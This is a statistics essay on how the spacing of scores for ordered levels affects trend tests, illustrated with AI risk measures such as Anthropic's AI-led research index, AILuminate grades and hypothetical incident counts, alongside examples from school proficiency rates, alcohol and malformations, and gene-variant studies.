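The ratio of the August share to the February share is at least 26, but its exact value depends on the February share, which is close to zero. The ratio is 52 if the February share was 0.5 per cent and 260 if it was 0.1 per cent. The implied shift varies much less, from 1.7 to 2.4 standard deviations.

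The shares at the other levels would show whether the rest of the work also changed. In August, more than 90 per cent was at AL3 or above and none was at AL5, so about 64 per cent was at AL3. The table compares this with two hypothetical distributions for February. For simplicity, the table lists all work below AL3 as AL2.

| | AL2 | AL3 | AL4 | Average level |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| February, if AI already collaborated on most work | 10% | 89% | 1% | 2.91 |
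| February, if people did most work with limited help | 70% | 29% | 1% | 2.31 |
| August | 10% | 64% | 26% | 3.16 |

If AI already collaborated on most work in February, the only change was that a quarter of the work moved from AL3 to AL4. If people had only limited help in February, most of the work moved up at least one level. Assuming equal steps between levels, the average level rose by 0.25 in the first case and 0.85 in the second. The normal model with a fixed spread would put about 34 per cent of February's work at AL3 or above, so comparing this with the actual share would be a useful test of the model.

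The share can also rise because the team takes on more work. Suppose a team had 100 tasks in February and AI led one of them. By August the team has added 34 small tasks that nobody had time for before, and AI leads all of these. AI now leads 35 of 134 tasks, or 26 per cent, although the team does the original 100 exactly as before. To rule this out, an evaluator would need the number of tasks at each level, and preferably their size.

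Someone also has to assign each piece of work to a level. Mint's *AI's role in building AI surging?* reports that Anthropic based the index on internal records, including Slack messages. Business Today's *Anthropic says Claude now leads 26% of its AI R&D work* reports that Anthropic warned about the lack of standard methods and the risk of using AI to evaluate work done by AI. If the raters tended to label borderline cases as "led" by AI, a modest change in their standards could add several percentage points to the share at AL4 without changing the average level much.

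A measure without a cut point is less sensitive to such decisions. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* describes an outside assessment that METR published in November. METR estimated that benchmark scores for Anthropic's models had grown 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as before, with a 95 per cent confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. This estimate measures results, while the index measures how people and AI divide the work, so both figures can be correct. But a reader who saw only the 26-fold increase could easily overestimate how much faster research had become. Outsiders can't fully check METR's wider conclusions either. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

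### Proficiency rates in American schools

Education researchers have studied the same problem with much more data. Under the No Child Left Behind Act of 2001, American states judged schools largely by the percentage of pupils who scored above a "proficient" cut point. Ho (2008) argued in *The problem with "proficiency"* that these percentages give a limited and unrepresentative picture of trends in test scores and of the gaps between groups of pupils.

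The gap between two groups in the share of cases above a cut point can widen or narrow depending on the cut point, even if both groups improve equally. Suppose two groups have normally distributed scores with the same spread, but one group's average is one standard deviation lower, and both then improve by 0.58 standard deviations.

| Cut point | Higher group | Lower group | Gap in percentage points |
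|---|---|---|---|
| Low | 90% → 97% | 61% → 81% | 29 → 16 |
| High | 5% → 14% | 0.4% → 2% | 5 → 12 |

An official would report that the lower group was catching up if they used the low cut point and falling behind if they used the high one, even though the difference between the groups' average scores had not changed. Comparing two AI developers by their shares of "high-risk" incidents could mislead in the same way.

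Cut points can also change what people do. In *Beyond the Bubble*, Ho cites growing evidence that proficiency targets encourage schools to concentrate on pupils just below the boundary, whose gains count while those of weaker or stronger pupils do not. If a regulator set AI companies a target for the share of incidents rated medium or above, they might similarly focus on incidents just over the boundary, where a small improvement would lower the rating, and the worst incidents could stay as bad as before.

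Even a correctly measured change does not show what caused it. The Shanker Institute's *If Your Evidence Is Changes In Proficiency Rates* argues that annual changes in proficiency rates are not valid evidence of the effects of schools or policies, partly because each year's pupils are different people. Anthropic's two half-years also cover different accounts, so the rise in the share of cases at medium or higher does not show that any individual attacker became more dangerous.

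Ho proposed reporting results across the whole distribution. For ordered AI levels, this means publishing the number of cases at every level in each period, so that readers can calculate the share above any cut point. If the share rises at every cut point, the average rises under any increasing set of scores, by the formula for average severity. If the share rises at some cut points and falls at others, as in the example with 200 incidents, readers can see that the direction of the trend depends on which cut point is chosen.

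Where cases have a finer score, as Anthropic's accounts do, a developer could also publish the median and quartiles for each period, or plot the full distribution. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience could publish separate monthly counts for scores of 5, 6, 7 and 8, and Anthropic could publish the share of its research at each level from AL0 to AL5 every month. These figures would not correct for changes in detection, but they might make those changes easier to notice. For instance, if investigators only recorded more detail about ordinary cases, the increase might be mostly just above the lowest cut point, with little change at the top.

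## Where the spacing can come from

If a developer publishes the number of cases at each level, readers can apply their own scores, but an evaluator who wants a single slope or p-value still has to choose a spacing between the scores. The table lists possible sources for that spacing.

| Source of the spacing | Assumption | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Equal steps | Every step adds the same amount to the probability of an incident | The spacing changes whenever someone splits or merges levels |
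| Published numerical boundaries | Risk rises in proportion to the published unit | Boundaries can move, and they don't show where systems lie between them |
| An anchor, such as task length | Risk rises in a straight line with the anchor or with some function of it | Somebody has to choose the function |
| Expert judgement | Experts know how risk grows from level to level | Experts disagree, and may already have the incidents in mind |
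| Ranks | The number of cases at each level reflects the distances between levels | The numbers usually reflect something else |
| Estimation from incidents | The incidents used for estimation follow the same pattern as those tested | The test is circular if they are the same incidents |

### Equal steps

Equal steps need no data, and with three groups of similar size they never lose more than a quarter of the test's efficiency. But the spacing then depends on how many levels the designers defined. If a developer splits the top level of three into two, equal steps put the old middle level a third of the way up the scale instead of halfway, although nobody has learned anything new about it. Anthropic made a similar change in March 2025, when it split its threshold for AI research into two.

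### Published boundaries: the AILuminate grades

Some schemes define their levels with numbers in a common unit. AILuminate, a benchmark from the industry consortium MLCommons, tests chatbots with prompts about hazards such as violent crime and self-harm, and grades each chatbot by the share of its responses that violate the MLCommons safety standard. MLCommons defines four of the five grades relative to a reference system. The last column of the table assumes that 2 per cent of the reference system's responses violate the standard.

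| Grade | Definition | Violating responses if the reference has 2% |
|---|---|---|
| Excellent | Below 0.1%, whatever the reference | Below 0.1% |
| Very Good | Less than 0.5 times the reference | 0.1–1% |
| Good | 0.5 to 1.5 times the reference | 1–3% |
| Fair | More than 1.5 times the reference | 3–6% |
| Poor | More than 3 times the reference | Above 6% |

An evaluator could score Very Good, Good and Fair by the midpoints of their ranges, which are 0.55, 2 and 4.5 per cent. Good is then 37 per cent of the way from Very Good to Fair (t = 0.37). But if the evaluator uses a logarithmic scale, because the boundaries are multiples, t is 0.65. The published numbers therefore don't determine whether Good is closer to Very Good or to Fair. Poor has no upper limit, so it has no midpoint on either scale.

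The boundaries also change with the reference. MLCommons formed the version 1.0 reference by combining the two safest openly available models with fewer than 15 billion parameters. *MLCommons Jailbreak Benchmark v1.0* (Maple, Yucel and colleagues, October 2026) kept the same multiples for a related test of resistance to prompts meant to bypass a model's safeguards. But it used the second-best accessible model as the reference, and its accessible models had up to 31 billion parameters.

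Suppose that 2.5 per cent of a system's responses are violations. Its grade is Good if the reference's violation rate is 2 per cent, Fair if that rate falls to 1 per cent, and Poor if it falls to 0.8 per cent. If the reference's rate falls to 0.2 per cent, no system can be graded Very Good, because half of that rate equals the fixed limit for Excellent. An evaluator who has the violation rates should use them instead of the grades, to avoid relying on a changing reference and guessing midpoints.

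### Anchors and their transformations

An anchor is a measured quantity that an evaluator uses to decide how far apart to space the levels. Task length is one candidate, and the evaluator can use either hours or their logarithm. The next table compares the two for the hypothetical scheme whose levels average 0.5, 1.5 and 10 hours. It uses the example with 100 deployments at each level, of which 7, 7 and 15 had an incident.

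| | Hours | Logarithm of hours |
|---|---|---|
| Middle position t | 0.11 | 0.37 |
| p-value | 0.028 | 0.039 |
| Slope | 0.88 percentage points per hour | 1.97 percentage points per doubling |
| Predicted incident share at 40 hours | 41% | 18% |

Using the logarithm of task length instead of hours hardly changes the p-value here, but it reduces the forecast for a future system with a task length of 40 hours by more than half. Measuring task length more accurately would not resolve this difference, because both columns use the same measurements.

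The spacing could also come from the Epoch Capabilities Index, which Epoch AI calculates from models' scores on many benchmarks by estimating how capable each model is and how hard each benchmark is. *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* notes that the index has risen roughly in a straight line over time while task lengths have risen exponentially, and calls the two graphs essentially the same picture with a transformed vertical axis. If so, scoring levels by the index is close to scoring them by the logarithm of task length, so t would be nearer 0.37 than 0.11. The essay concludes that neither graph really measures AI capability, and it offers no better axis. An evaluator of incidents has a narrower problem, because the scores only have to rise in line with the probability of an incident.

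Training compute has the same ambiguity, but it is more extreme. If three levels average 10^24, 10^25 and 10^26 operations, t is 0.09 if measured in operations and 0.5 if measured in their logarithm. Compute is also an incomplete measure of capability. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 language models and found that a model's size mostly determined its knowledge, whereas logical and quantitative reasoning improved in models that work through a problem at length before answering. Two models with the same training compute could therefore differ greatly in reasoning.

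### Evidence about how risk grows

To choose between hours and their logarithm, an evaluator needs to know how the probability of an incident changes with task length, which depends partly on what the incidents involve. Suppose harm occurs when a system completes a particular harmful task, and its chance of success follows METR's curve with k = 1. A system with a 50% time horizon of h hours then completes a task of L hours with probability h/(h + L). The table shows these probabilities at the three levels for harmful tasks of different lengths.

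| Length of the harmful task | Level averaging 0.5 hours | Level averaging 1.5 hours | Level averaging 10 hours | Right value of t |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 83% | 94% | 99% | 0.66 |
| 2 hours | 20% | 43% | 83% | 0.36 |
| 100 hours | 0.5% | 1.5% | 9.1% | 0.11 |

If the harmful task takes 100 hours, far beyond all three levels, the chance of success rises almost in proportion to the horizon, so hours are the right scale. If it takes 2 hours, it lies within the range of the levels, and the logarithm gives nearly the right spacing. If it takes 6 minutes, neither scale is right, because systems at the middle level already succeed almost as often as those at the top.

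The same three levels may therefore need different scores for different harms. An evaluator could estimate how long a skilled person would need for the tasks behind past incidents, and use that estimate to choose the scale. This would work better for deliberate misuse than for accidents. If a coding agent is equally likely to delete the wrong files in any minute of work, the risk depends on the length of the tasks users give it. Many users give a very capable agent short tasks.

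Incident rates at intermediate task lengths would be more direct evidence. Suppose that 6 per cent of deployments have an incident at 1 hour and 21 per cent at 16 hours. If risk rises linearly with hours, the rate at 4 hours should be 9 per cent. If it rises with the logarithm of hours, 4 hours is halfway and the rate should be 13.5 per cent. Even if an evaluator knew the rates at both ends exactly, they would need about 360 deployments at 4 hours for an 80 per cent chance of telling the two patterns apart. The deployments would also need similar safeguards and monitoring, or a difference in detection could look like a difference in how risk grows.

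### Replacing one anchor with another

An evaluator who can't justify one anchor can check how much the results change with others. Wang, Lobanova and colleagues (2026) did this in *AI Revealed Preferences*, a study in which 20 language models had to choose between two tasks and then carry out the one they chose. The study's main measure of capability was the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, a composite of benchmark scores. One finding was that more capable models made more consistent choices.

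Wang and colleagues then recalculated 15 correlations with capability using six other measures: two versions of a ranking based on users' votes, the Epoch Capabilities Index, scores on a graduate-level science test, scores on a coding index, and the model's release date. Fourteen of the 15 correlations had the same sign under all six measures, and the exception was close to zero.

The sizes of the correlations varied much more. The correlation between capability and the length of the essays that models wrote when free to write anything was 0.13 with one measure and 0.40 with another. At the usual 5 per cent threshold, 7 of the 15 correlations were significant with all six measures, 3 with none, and 5 with only some. Picking a different measure would rarely have changed the direction of a trend that an evaluator reported, but it might have changed whether the trend was significant.

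This is only a moderately hard test of the choice of anchor, because the seven measures rank the models in similar orders (the rank correlations between the main index and the others are 0.75 to 0.97). Some of the differences in size also come from the sample, since the Epoch index covered only 16 of the 20 models and the science test only 15. Wang and colleagues studied preferences, so their results don't show how incidents would behave.

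### ADeLe's claim to meaningful distances

Zhou and colleagues tried to define the distance between capability levels in ADeLe ("annotated demand levels"), a set of 16,108 test questions taken from existing benchmarks. *Nature* published a version of the study in April 2026, according to Cambridge Judge Business School's *New study's model predicts how AI will perform on unseen tasks*.

ADeLe rates each question from 0 to 5 or above on 18 scales, such as logical reasoning or knowledge of natural sciences, by how much of that ability the question demands. The language model GPT-4o assigns the ratings using written descriptions of each level. A model's ability on a scale is the level at which it answers half the questions correctly, counting only questions that demand less on the other scales. Llama-3.1-405B-Instruct, for example, has an ability of 4.3 in natural sciences.

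In the 2025 version of the study, Zhou and colleagues say they designed these as ratio scales, so that a question at level 6 demands twice as much as one at level 3. They set the distance between levels with a rule about people. A question belongs at level l if at least 95 per cent of random groups of 10^l people would contain someone who answers it correctly. (They take the highest such l, but any larger group would also meet the condition, so they presumably mean the lowest.)

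The rule puts a question at level 1 if between 26 and 95 per cent of people can answer it, at level 2 if 3 to 26 per cent can, and at level 3 if 0.3 to 3 per cent can. The percentages fall tenfold with each further level. Equal steps on the scale are therefore roughly equal steps in the logarithm of the share of people who can answer, although level 1 is only a little over half as wide as each higher level.

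Zhou and colleagues explain the claim about ratios in terms of log odds. The log odds of a correct answer are the logarithm of the probability of success divided by the probability of failure, so they are zero when a model succeeds half the time. According to the paper, doubling the level should halve the log odds. Their own fitted curves contradict this. For Llama, the curve has the form

log odds = k(4.3 − level)

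where k is the steepness of the curve. At level 2 the log odds are 2.3k, and at level 4 they are 0.3k, which is about an eighth as much, not half. From level 3 to level 6 they fall from 1.3k to −1.7k, which changes their sign. Doubling the level halves the log odds only at one point on the curve, from level 1.43 to level 2.87. If the claim held everywhere, the log odds of a model that started above zero would never reach zero. The model would succeed more than half the time on questions of any difficulty, and its ability, as the paper defines it, would be infinite.

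If the curve fits, it supports the weaker claim that ADeLe is an interval scale in log odds, because each additional level reduces the log odds by the same amount, k. A trend test needs no more than that. But Llama's curve for natural sciences is based on only four average success rates, at levels 2 to 5. A stronger check would compare the drops in log odds from level 2 to 3, 3 to 4 and 4 to 5 across all 15 models. If one drop were consistently larger than the others, the scores for those two levels should be further apart.

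Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that the written descriptions only give examples on an ordinal scale from 0 to 5, and that raters never assign values in between. They argue that researchers commonly treat scales with five or more levels as interval scales, and that their rule gives the levels a meaning beyond rank. However, they did not test questions on groups of up to 100,000 people. They based the rule on education statistics and extended it to the other scales as a rule of thumb. Five human raters and GPT-4o agreed well on which level a question belongs to (average agreement index 0.86, where 0.7 counts as good), but raters can agree perfectly even when the levels are very unevenly spaced.

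### Expert judgement

If no measured quantity seems suitable, an evaluator can place the middle level by asking experts how many incidents they would expect per 100 deployments at each level. The right scores rise linearly with that number, so answers of 1, 2 and 6 would give t = 0.2. Asking how much more capable the middle level is works less well, because an expert may be thinking of hours, their logarithm or something else.

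Experts may disagree widely. Suppose five of them give values for t of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3, 0.6 and 0.8. The average is 0.4, which gives p = 0.043 for the counts of 7, 7 and 15. But the first expert's value gives 0.028 and the last one's gives 0.15, so the average hides a disagreement about whether the result is significant. The experts may also have read about the incidents that the evaluator plans to test. Someone who knows that nearly all the serious incidents involved top-level systems is likely to put the middle level near the bottom. The data would then influence the scores even though nobody ran a calculation.

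### Ranks: drinking in pregnancy and malformations

Average ranks, or midranks, can work badly, even though they look more objective because calculating them doesn't require anyone's opinion. The statisticians Barry Graubard and Edward Korn showed this in 1987 with a study of 32,574 births that recorded how much alcohol the mothers drank in early pregnancy and whether the babies had a malformation of the sex organs. *The Assignment of Scores Procedure for Ordinal Categorical Data* (Chen and Wang, 2014) reproduces the data. In the table, each set of scores runs from 0 to 1 to make the spacing easier to compare.

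| Drinks per day | Births | Malformations | Per 1,000 births | Equal steps | Dose midpoints | Midranks |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 17,114 | 48 | 2.8 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Less than 1 | 14,502 | 38 | 2.6 | 0.25 | 0.07 | 0.66 |
| 1–2 | 793 | 5 | 6.3 | 0.50 | 0.21 | 0.98 |
| 3–5 | 127 | 1 | 7.9 | 0.75 | 0.57 | 0.997 |
| 6 or more | 38 | 1 | 26.3 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| **p-value** | | | | **0.18** | **0.010** | **0.55** |

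The dose midpoints are 0, 0.5, 1.5, 4 and 7 drinks a day, where 7 is a guess for the open-ended top category. The trend is clearly significant with these scores but not with equally spaced ones, and there is almost no sign of it with midranks.

To calculate midranks, a computer lines up all the mothers from the lightest to the heaviest drinkers and gives everyone in a category the average position of that category. The 17,114 mothers who did not drink occupy positions 1 to 17,114, so each gets 8,557.5. The gap between two neighbouring categories is

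gap = (nᵢ + nᵢ₊₁) / 2

where nᵢ and nᵢ₊₁ are the numbers of people in them. Between no drinks and less than one drink, the gap is 15,808. Between 3–5 drinks and 6 or more it is 82.5, or about 190 times smaller, although the difference in alcohol is six times larger. Midranks therefore treat a mother who has one or two drinks a day as almost identical to one who has six or more, simply because few mothers drink that much. The test then mostly compares non-drinkers with very light drinkers, whose babies had malformations at nearly the same rate.

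For three AI levels, the formula gives

t = (n₁ + n₂) / (n₁ + 2n₂ + n₃)

so t depends only on how many systems are at each level. With 45, 50 and 5 systems it is 0.63. If developers release another 100 systems at the top level, it falls to 0.38, even if the new systems are no more capable than the first five. Midranks make sense only if the number of cases between two points measures the distance between them, and the number of AI systems at a level depends mainly on how many models developers choose to release.

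The result with dose midpoints is not strong evidence of harm from drinking either. If the one affected baby in the top category had been healthy, the p-value would have risen from 0.010 to 0.30. The normal approximation behind these p-values is also doubtful, because at the overall rate the expected number of malformations in that category was only 0.11. The example is good evidence that the choice of scores matters, but it can't show which scores are right.

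Chen and Wang propose a more flexible use of group sizes. The evaluator assumes a distribution for the underlying quantity, cuts it into slices that match the share of cases at each level, and scores each level by the average of its slice. In the drinking data, the two-sided p-value is 0.23 if the distribution is normal, 0.037 if it is exponential and 0.005 if it is lognormal. The lognormal scores are close to the dose midpoints, and the distribution's long upper tail is plausible for alcohol consumption in a large population.

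However, Chen and Wang also cite the lognormal scores' very small p-value as a sign that the scores fit the data well. This is wrong, because a small p-value shows only that the scores are associated with the malformations. An analyst who tried several distributions and kept the one with the smallest p-value would too often find trends that don't exist.

### Estimating the spacing from incidents

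Other methods estimate the spacing openly. *Assigning scores for ordered categorical responses* uses a simulation and a case study to illustrate the dangers of equal spacing when the level is the outcome, and recommends scores from the ordered stereotype model. The model relates the probability of each level to an explanatory variable:

log(P(level k) / P(level 1)) = αₖ + φₖβx

where

- x is the explanatory variable, such as the year;
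- αₖ sets how common level k is when x is zero;
- β is the effect of x;
- φₖ is the score of level k, with φ₁ = 0, the top score equal to 1, and the others in order between them.

With three levels of severity, φ₂ is the middle position t. Suppose an incident tracker records 40, 50 and 10 incidents at levels 1, 2 and 3 in one year and 30, 50 and 20 in the next. The ratio of level 2 to level 1 rises from 1.25 to 1.67, an increase of 0.29 in its logarithm. The ratio of level 3 to level 1 rises from 0.25 to 0.67, an increase of 0.98 in its logarithm. Dividing the first logarithmic increase by the second gives φ₂ = 0.29.

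A φ₂ of 0.29 means that the change from one year to the next separated level 2 from level 1 only 29 per cent as strongly as it separated level 3 from level 1. It doesn't mean that a level 2 incident is 29 per cent as bad as a level 3 incident. A different explanatory variable could give a different spacing for the same levels, so φ₂ can't replace a judgement about severity weights. The estimate is also very imprecise, since with 200 incidents its approximate 95 per cent confidence interval runs from 0 to 0.87.

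Optimal scaling, an older approach, chooses the level scores that correlate most strongly with another variable. If that variable is task length, the best scores are the average task lengths at each level, which is the same as using an anchor. If it is whether a system had an incident, the best scores are the shares of systems with an incident at each level. Shares of 7, 7 and 15 per cent can be rescaled to 0, 0 and 1.

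Scores of 0, 0 and 1 give z = 2.21 and p = 0.027, but the test is circular because the evaluator derived the scores from the same 29 incidents that the test uses as evidence. Optimal scaling gives the most favourable of all possible score patterns, so z² is 4.89, the same as the Pearson chi-squared statistic. Pearson's test allows for every pattern and gives p = 0.087.

In large samples, an evaluator who estimated the scores in this way and then used the ordinary trend test would reject a true null hypothesis about 15 per cent of the time with three levels and 43 per cent of the time with five. Requiring the scores to follow the order of the levels lowers the rate for three equal groups only to about 10 per cent.

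The remedy is to estimate the spacing from one set of incidents and test the trend in another. The evaluator could divide the systems at random into two halves, but using less data weakens the test. A test with an 80 per cent chance of detecting a real trend in the full data has only about a 51 per cent chance in half of it, even if the other half gives exactly the right spacing. All reports about one system should go into the same half, or a single faulty deployment could influence both the scores and the test.

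Incidents from an earlier period avoid this loss, as do failures in controlled tests. Using either means assuming that risk grows from level to level in the same way as in the new data. Earlier incidents may be a poor guide if the top level has since filled with more capable systems, and controlled tests may leave out the safeguards and users that affect incidents in practice. Two public databases don't count as separate data if both collect the same news reports. If the earlier data are consistent with any t between 0 and 0.87, as in the example with 200 incidents, the evaluator learns little more from them than the order of the levels.

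## Tests that do not depend on one spacing

An evaluator can choose a spacing using measured anchors, expert judgement or earlier incidents, but a critic can object to any of these choices. The evaluator can instead calculate the result for every spacing that keeps the levels in order, or use a test that can detect several patterns of increase. Some of these tests have a built-in spacing that users may not notice.

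### The smallest and largest result

Kimeldorf, Sampson and Whitaker (1992), in *Min and Max Scorings for Two-Sample Ordinal Data*, proposed reporting the smallest and largest test statistic that any increasing scores can produce. If both are significant in the same direction, or neither is significant, the choice of spacing can't change the verdict. Their method compares two groups, which for the evaluator are the deployments that had an incident and those that did not. When incidents tend to rise with the level, it works as follows:

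1. At each cut point, compare the share of each group that lies above it. If the deployments with incidents have the larger share at every cut point, no increasing scores can make z negative.
2. To find the largest z, take the incident share at each level. Wherever the share falls from one level to the next, replace both values with their combined share, and repeat until there are no falls left. Statisticians call this isotonic regression. The resulting shares, used as scores, give the largest z because they are the increasing pattern closest to the data.
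3. To find the smallest z, split the levels in two at each cut point in turn, scoring everything below it 0 and everything above it 1. The smallest z among these splits is the smallest that any increasing scores can give.

Checking the splits is enough because any set of increasing scores is a weighted sum of them. The numerators of z add up with the same weights, but the standard deviation of a sum is never more than the sum of the standard deviations. The z for any increasing scores therefore can't be lower than the lowest z among the splits.

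If the comparison in step 1 changes direction across cut points, the range of z includes zero. The evaluator then finds the smallest z by applying step 2 to the shares of deployments without an incident and reversing the sign of the result.

Kimeldorf and colleagues illustrated the method with three data sets, using the t statistic, which is almost equal to z in large samples.

| Comparison | Ordered levels | Smallest t | Largest t |
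|---|---|---|---|
| 156 girls and 152 boys in juvenile courts | Four outcomes, from counselling and release to referral to court | −5.85 | −4.22 |
| 281 non-smokers and 97 smokers | Five opinions of an anti-smoking advertisement | −0.81 | 1.05 |
| 64 ulcer patients on two treatments | Four outcomes, from a larger ulcer to a healed one | 1.42 | 2.51 |

In the first comparison, the courts treated girls more leniently than boys, and the difference is highly significant with any spacing. In the second, no spacing gives a significant difference. The result depends on the spacing only in the third, where the two-sided p-value ranges from about 0.015 to 0.16.

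The ulcer result depends less on the choice of scores than this range suggests. The smallest t comes from treating every outcome short of complete healing as equally bad. With scores of 0, 1, 2 and 3, t is 2.36, and the difference stays significant until the last step is about 3.4 times as large as each of the others. A doctor who thought a last step that large was unreasonable could accept the result.

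In the example with 7, 7 and 15 incidents, the incident share never falls from one level to the next, so the shares need no pooling. Rescaled to run from 0 to 1, they become scores of 0, 0 and 1, which give the largest z, 2.21. The only other split, 0, 1 and 1, gives the smallest, 1.11. The p-value is between 0.027 and 0.27, and it is below 0.05 only if the middle score, t, is less than about 0.46. The hypothetical task lengths give a t of 0.11 in hours and 0.37 on a log scale, both below this limit.

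Kimeldorf and colleagues suggested measuring what fraction of the possible scores gives a significant result. Here it is 46 per cent of the range of t. This figure can be read as the probability that the right spacing gives a significant result only if every value of t is equally plausible, and it is not the probability that the trend is real.

The method can also show that an apparent disagreement is unimportant. With 10, 15 and 9 incidents, two evaluators could report slopes in opposite directions, but z ranges only from −0.90 to 0.52, so neither has significant evidence of a trend. The disagreement is more serious for the invented incident tracker that recorded 40, 50 and 10 incidents in one year and 55, 25 and 20 in the next. Its z ranges from −2.12 to 1.98, and these extremes are the contradictory results given by the two possible cut points.

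### Narrowing the range

An evaluator who can't defend one spacing may still be able to rule out some spacings. Kimeldorf and colleagues give the example of requiring the second step to be at most twice as large as the first. The table applies such limits to the counts of 7, 7 and 15.

| Limit on the spacing | Middle position t | z | p-value |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0–1 | 1.11–2.21 | 0.027–0.27 |
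| Neither step more than twice the other | 0.33–0.67 | 1.67–2.09 | 0.037–0.095 |
| Upper step at least as large as the lower | 0–0.5 | 1.91–2.21 | 0.027–0.056 |
| Upper step at least twice the lower | 0–0.33 | 2.09–2.21 | 0.027–0.037 |

Knowing that the upper step is at least as large as the lower one removes most of the uncertainty, but it doesn't quite settle whether the result is significant. The result is significant if the upper step is at least 20 per cent larger, and checking that is easier than finding the exact value of t.

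With three levels, an evaluator can plot z against t and read off the part of the curve that the limits allow. With more levels, checking every split does not find the smallest z when there are limits, so the evaluator needs an optimisation program.

*Min and max scorings for two sample partially ordered categorical data* (Sampson and Singh, 2002) extends the range method to levels that are only partly ordered. OpenAI, for instance, assigns levels separately for cybersecurity and biology. A system at High in both fields ranks above a system at High in only one, but there is no obvious order between High in cybersecurity alone and High in biology alone.

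Suppose there are 100 deployments in each of four groups, and incidents occur in 5 where neither capability is at High, 12 where only cybersecurity is, 6 where only biology is, and 13 where both are. Across all the scores that respect the partial order, z ranges from 0.35 to 2.47. It is lowest when the scores depend only on biology and highest when they put cybersecurity well above biology. An evaluator who merged the two fields into one overall level would have chosen how to weigh them without reporting that choice.

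### Why the largest value needs a correction

If the smallest z is above 1.96, the evaluator can claim a significant trend without correction, since every spacing chosen in advance would have led to the same claim. This rule is very cautious. With three equal groups and a large sample, it rejects a true null hypothesis only about 0.9 per cent of the time. It would also reduce an 80 per cent chance of detecting a straight-line trend to about 53 per cent.

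The largest z has the opposite problem, because the incident data determine its spacing. A z of 2.21 from the best of all possible spacings is therefore weaker evidence than a z of 2.21 from one fixed spacing. For three equal groups, comparing the largest absolute z with its own distribution raises the p-value from 0.027 to about 0.056.

The statistician D. J. Bartholomew had already worked out this distribution in 1959 for tests that look for a change in one direction. In the version for incidents that Consiglio and colleagues describe, his statistic is

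T = Σ nᵢ(p*ᵢ − p)² / (p(1 − p))

where

- nᵢ is the number of systems at level i;
- p*ᵢ is the incident share at level i after isotonic regression;
- p is the overall incident share.

T is the square of the largest z that increasing scores can give, or zero if none of them gives a positive z. Bartholomew's test therefore has no fixed scoring. It lets the data choose the scores and allows for that choice when calculating the p-value. For three equal groups in a large sample,

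p-value = ½ P(χ²₁ > T) + ⅙ P(χ²₂ > T)

where χ²₁ and χ²₂ follow chi-squared distributions with one and two degrees of freedom. The fractions are the probabilities that pooling leaves two or three different shares when the null hypothesis is true. In the remaining third of cases it leaves only one, and T is zero.

For 7, 7 and 15 incidents, T is 4.89, above the 5 per cent critical value of 3.82. The one-sided p-value, which counts only increases, is 0.028. Equally spaced scores give the same p-value, so in this example the correction cancels the gain from the better fit.

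Bartholomew's test can be much more useful when the doses are very uneven. Consiglio and colleagues give a hypothetical experiment with doses of 0, 2.5, 25 and 250 units, in which 0, 1, 4 and 3 subjects respond in four groups of ten. Isotonic regression combines the last two groups, giving shares of 0, 10, 35 and 35 per cent. T is 5.94, above the critical value of 4.53 for four groups. The Cochran–Armitage test, by contrast, was significant with the logarithms of the doses as scores but not with the doses themselves.

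These critical values are unreliable in small samples. Consiglio and colleagues found that the values kept the false-positive rate below 5 per cent with three groups of ten, but not in the other three designs. They recommend an exact version of the test that uses the highest p-value over all possible underlying response rates.

They also found that Bartholomew's test was more powerful than the Cochran–Armitage test even when the response rate rose in a straight line, which is surprising because equally spaced scores suit a straight line. The Cochran–Armitage p-value of 0.26 in their dose example is two-sided. If their power calculations also compared a two-sided Cochran–Armitage test with Bartholomew's one-sided test, that could explain the difference.

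### Combining a few scorings

Geneticists have a closely related problem with three ordered groups. They compare people who carry zero, one or two copies of a gene variant, and often don't know whether one copy is enough to raise the risk of a disease. Zheng, Freidlin and colleagues (2003), in *Choice of Scores in Trend Tests for Case-Control Studies of Candidate-Gene Associations*, examined which scores need the smallest sample in each case:

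- If the variant matters only when a person has two copies (a recessive effect), the best scores are 0, 0 and 1.
- If one copy has the full effect (a dominant effect), they are 0, 1 and 1.
- If each copy adds the same amount (an additive effect), they are 0, 0.5 and 1, at least when the effect is small.

A geneticist who doesn't know which pattern is right can calculate z with all three sets of scores and use the largest absolute value. The p-value for this maximum test comes from shuffling the cases among the groups many times and calculating the largest of the three values each time. For 7, 7 and 15 incidents, the three values are 2.21, 1.91 and 1.11. With equal groups and a large sample, the largest must exceed about 2.24 instead of 1.96 to be significant at 5 per cent, so 2.21 falls just short, with a p-value of 0.054. The usual simple correction, multiplying the smallest p-value by three,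 would give 0.081, which is too strict because the three tests use the same incidents and their results are correlated.

The table compares several one-sided tests at the 5 per cent level, applied to three equal groups. The groups contain enough cases for a test using the right scores to have an 80 per cent chance of detecting an increase.

| Test | Chance of detection if t is really 0.5 | Chance of detection if t is really 0 |
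|---|---|---|
| Equal steps (t = 0.5) | 80% | 69% |
| Scores of 0, 1 and 1 (t = 1) | 69% | 34% |
| Maximum of the three scorings | 77% | 74% |
| Bartholomew's test | 77% | 74% |

The maximum test has a few percentage points less power than a test with equally spaced scores when that spacing is right, and a few points more when it is badly wrong. The choice between the two tests matters little for three groups of similar size, but a single scoring also gives a slope.

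Another approach, the efficiency-robust test, uses one compromise scoring. The evaluator adds the z values from the two most different scorings and rescales the total:

z = (z₀ + z₁) / √(2(1 + ρ))

where z₀ comes from scores of 0, 0 and 1, z₁ comes from scores of 0, 1 and 1, and ρ is the correlation between these two sets of scores. Because this is a fixed combination, z follows the standard normal distribution in large samples and needs no further correction. With three levels, the result is the same as an ordinary trend test with

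t = √(q₃(1 − q₃)) / ( √(q₃(1 − q₃)) + √(q₁(1 − q₁)) )

where q₁ and q₃ are the shares of systems at the bottom and top levels. For equal groups this gives t = 0.5, which is one justification for equal steps. But with 45, 50 and 5 per cent of systems at the three levels, t is 0.30. The test then has a relative efficiency of at least 60 per cent whatever the right spacing is, compared with as little as 30 per cent for equal steps.

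The formula depends on group sizes, as average ranks do, but uses them to limit the worst-case loss of power rather than to estimate how far apart the levels are.

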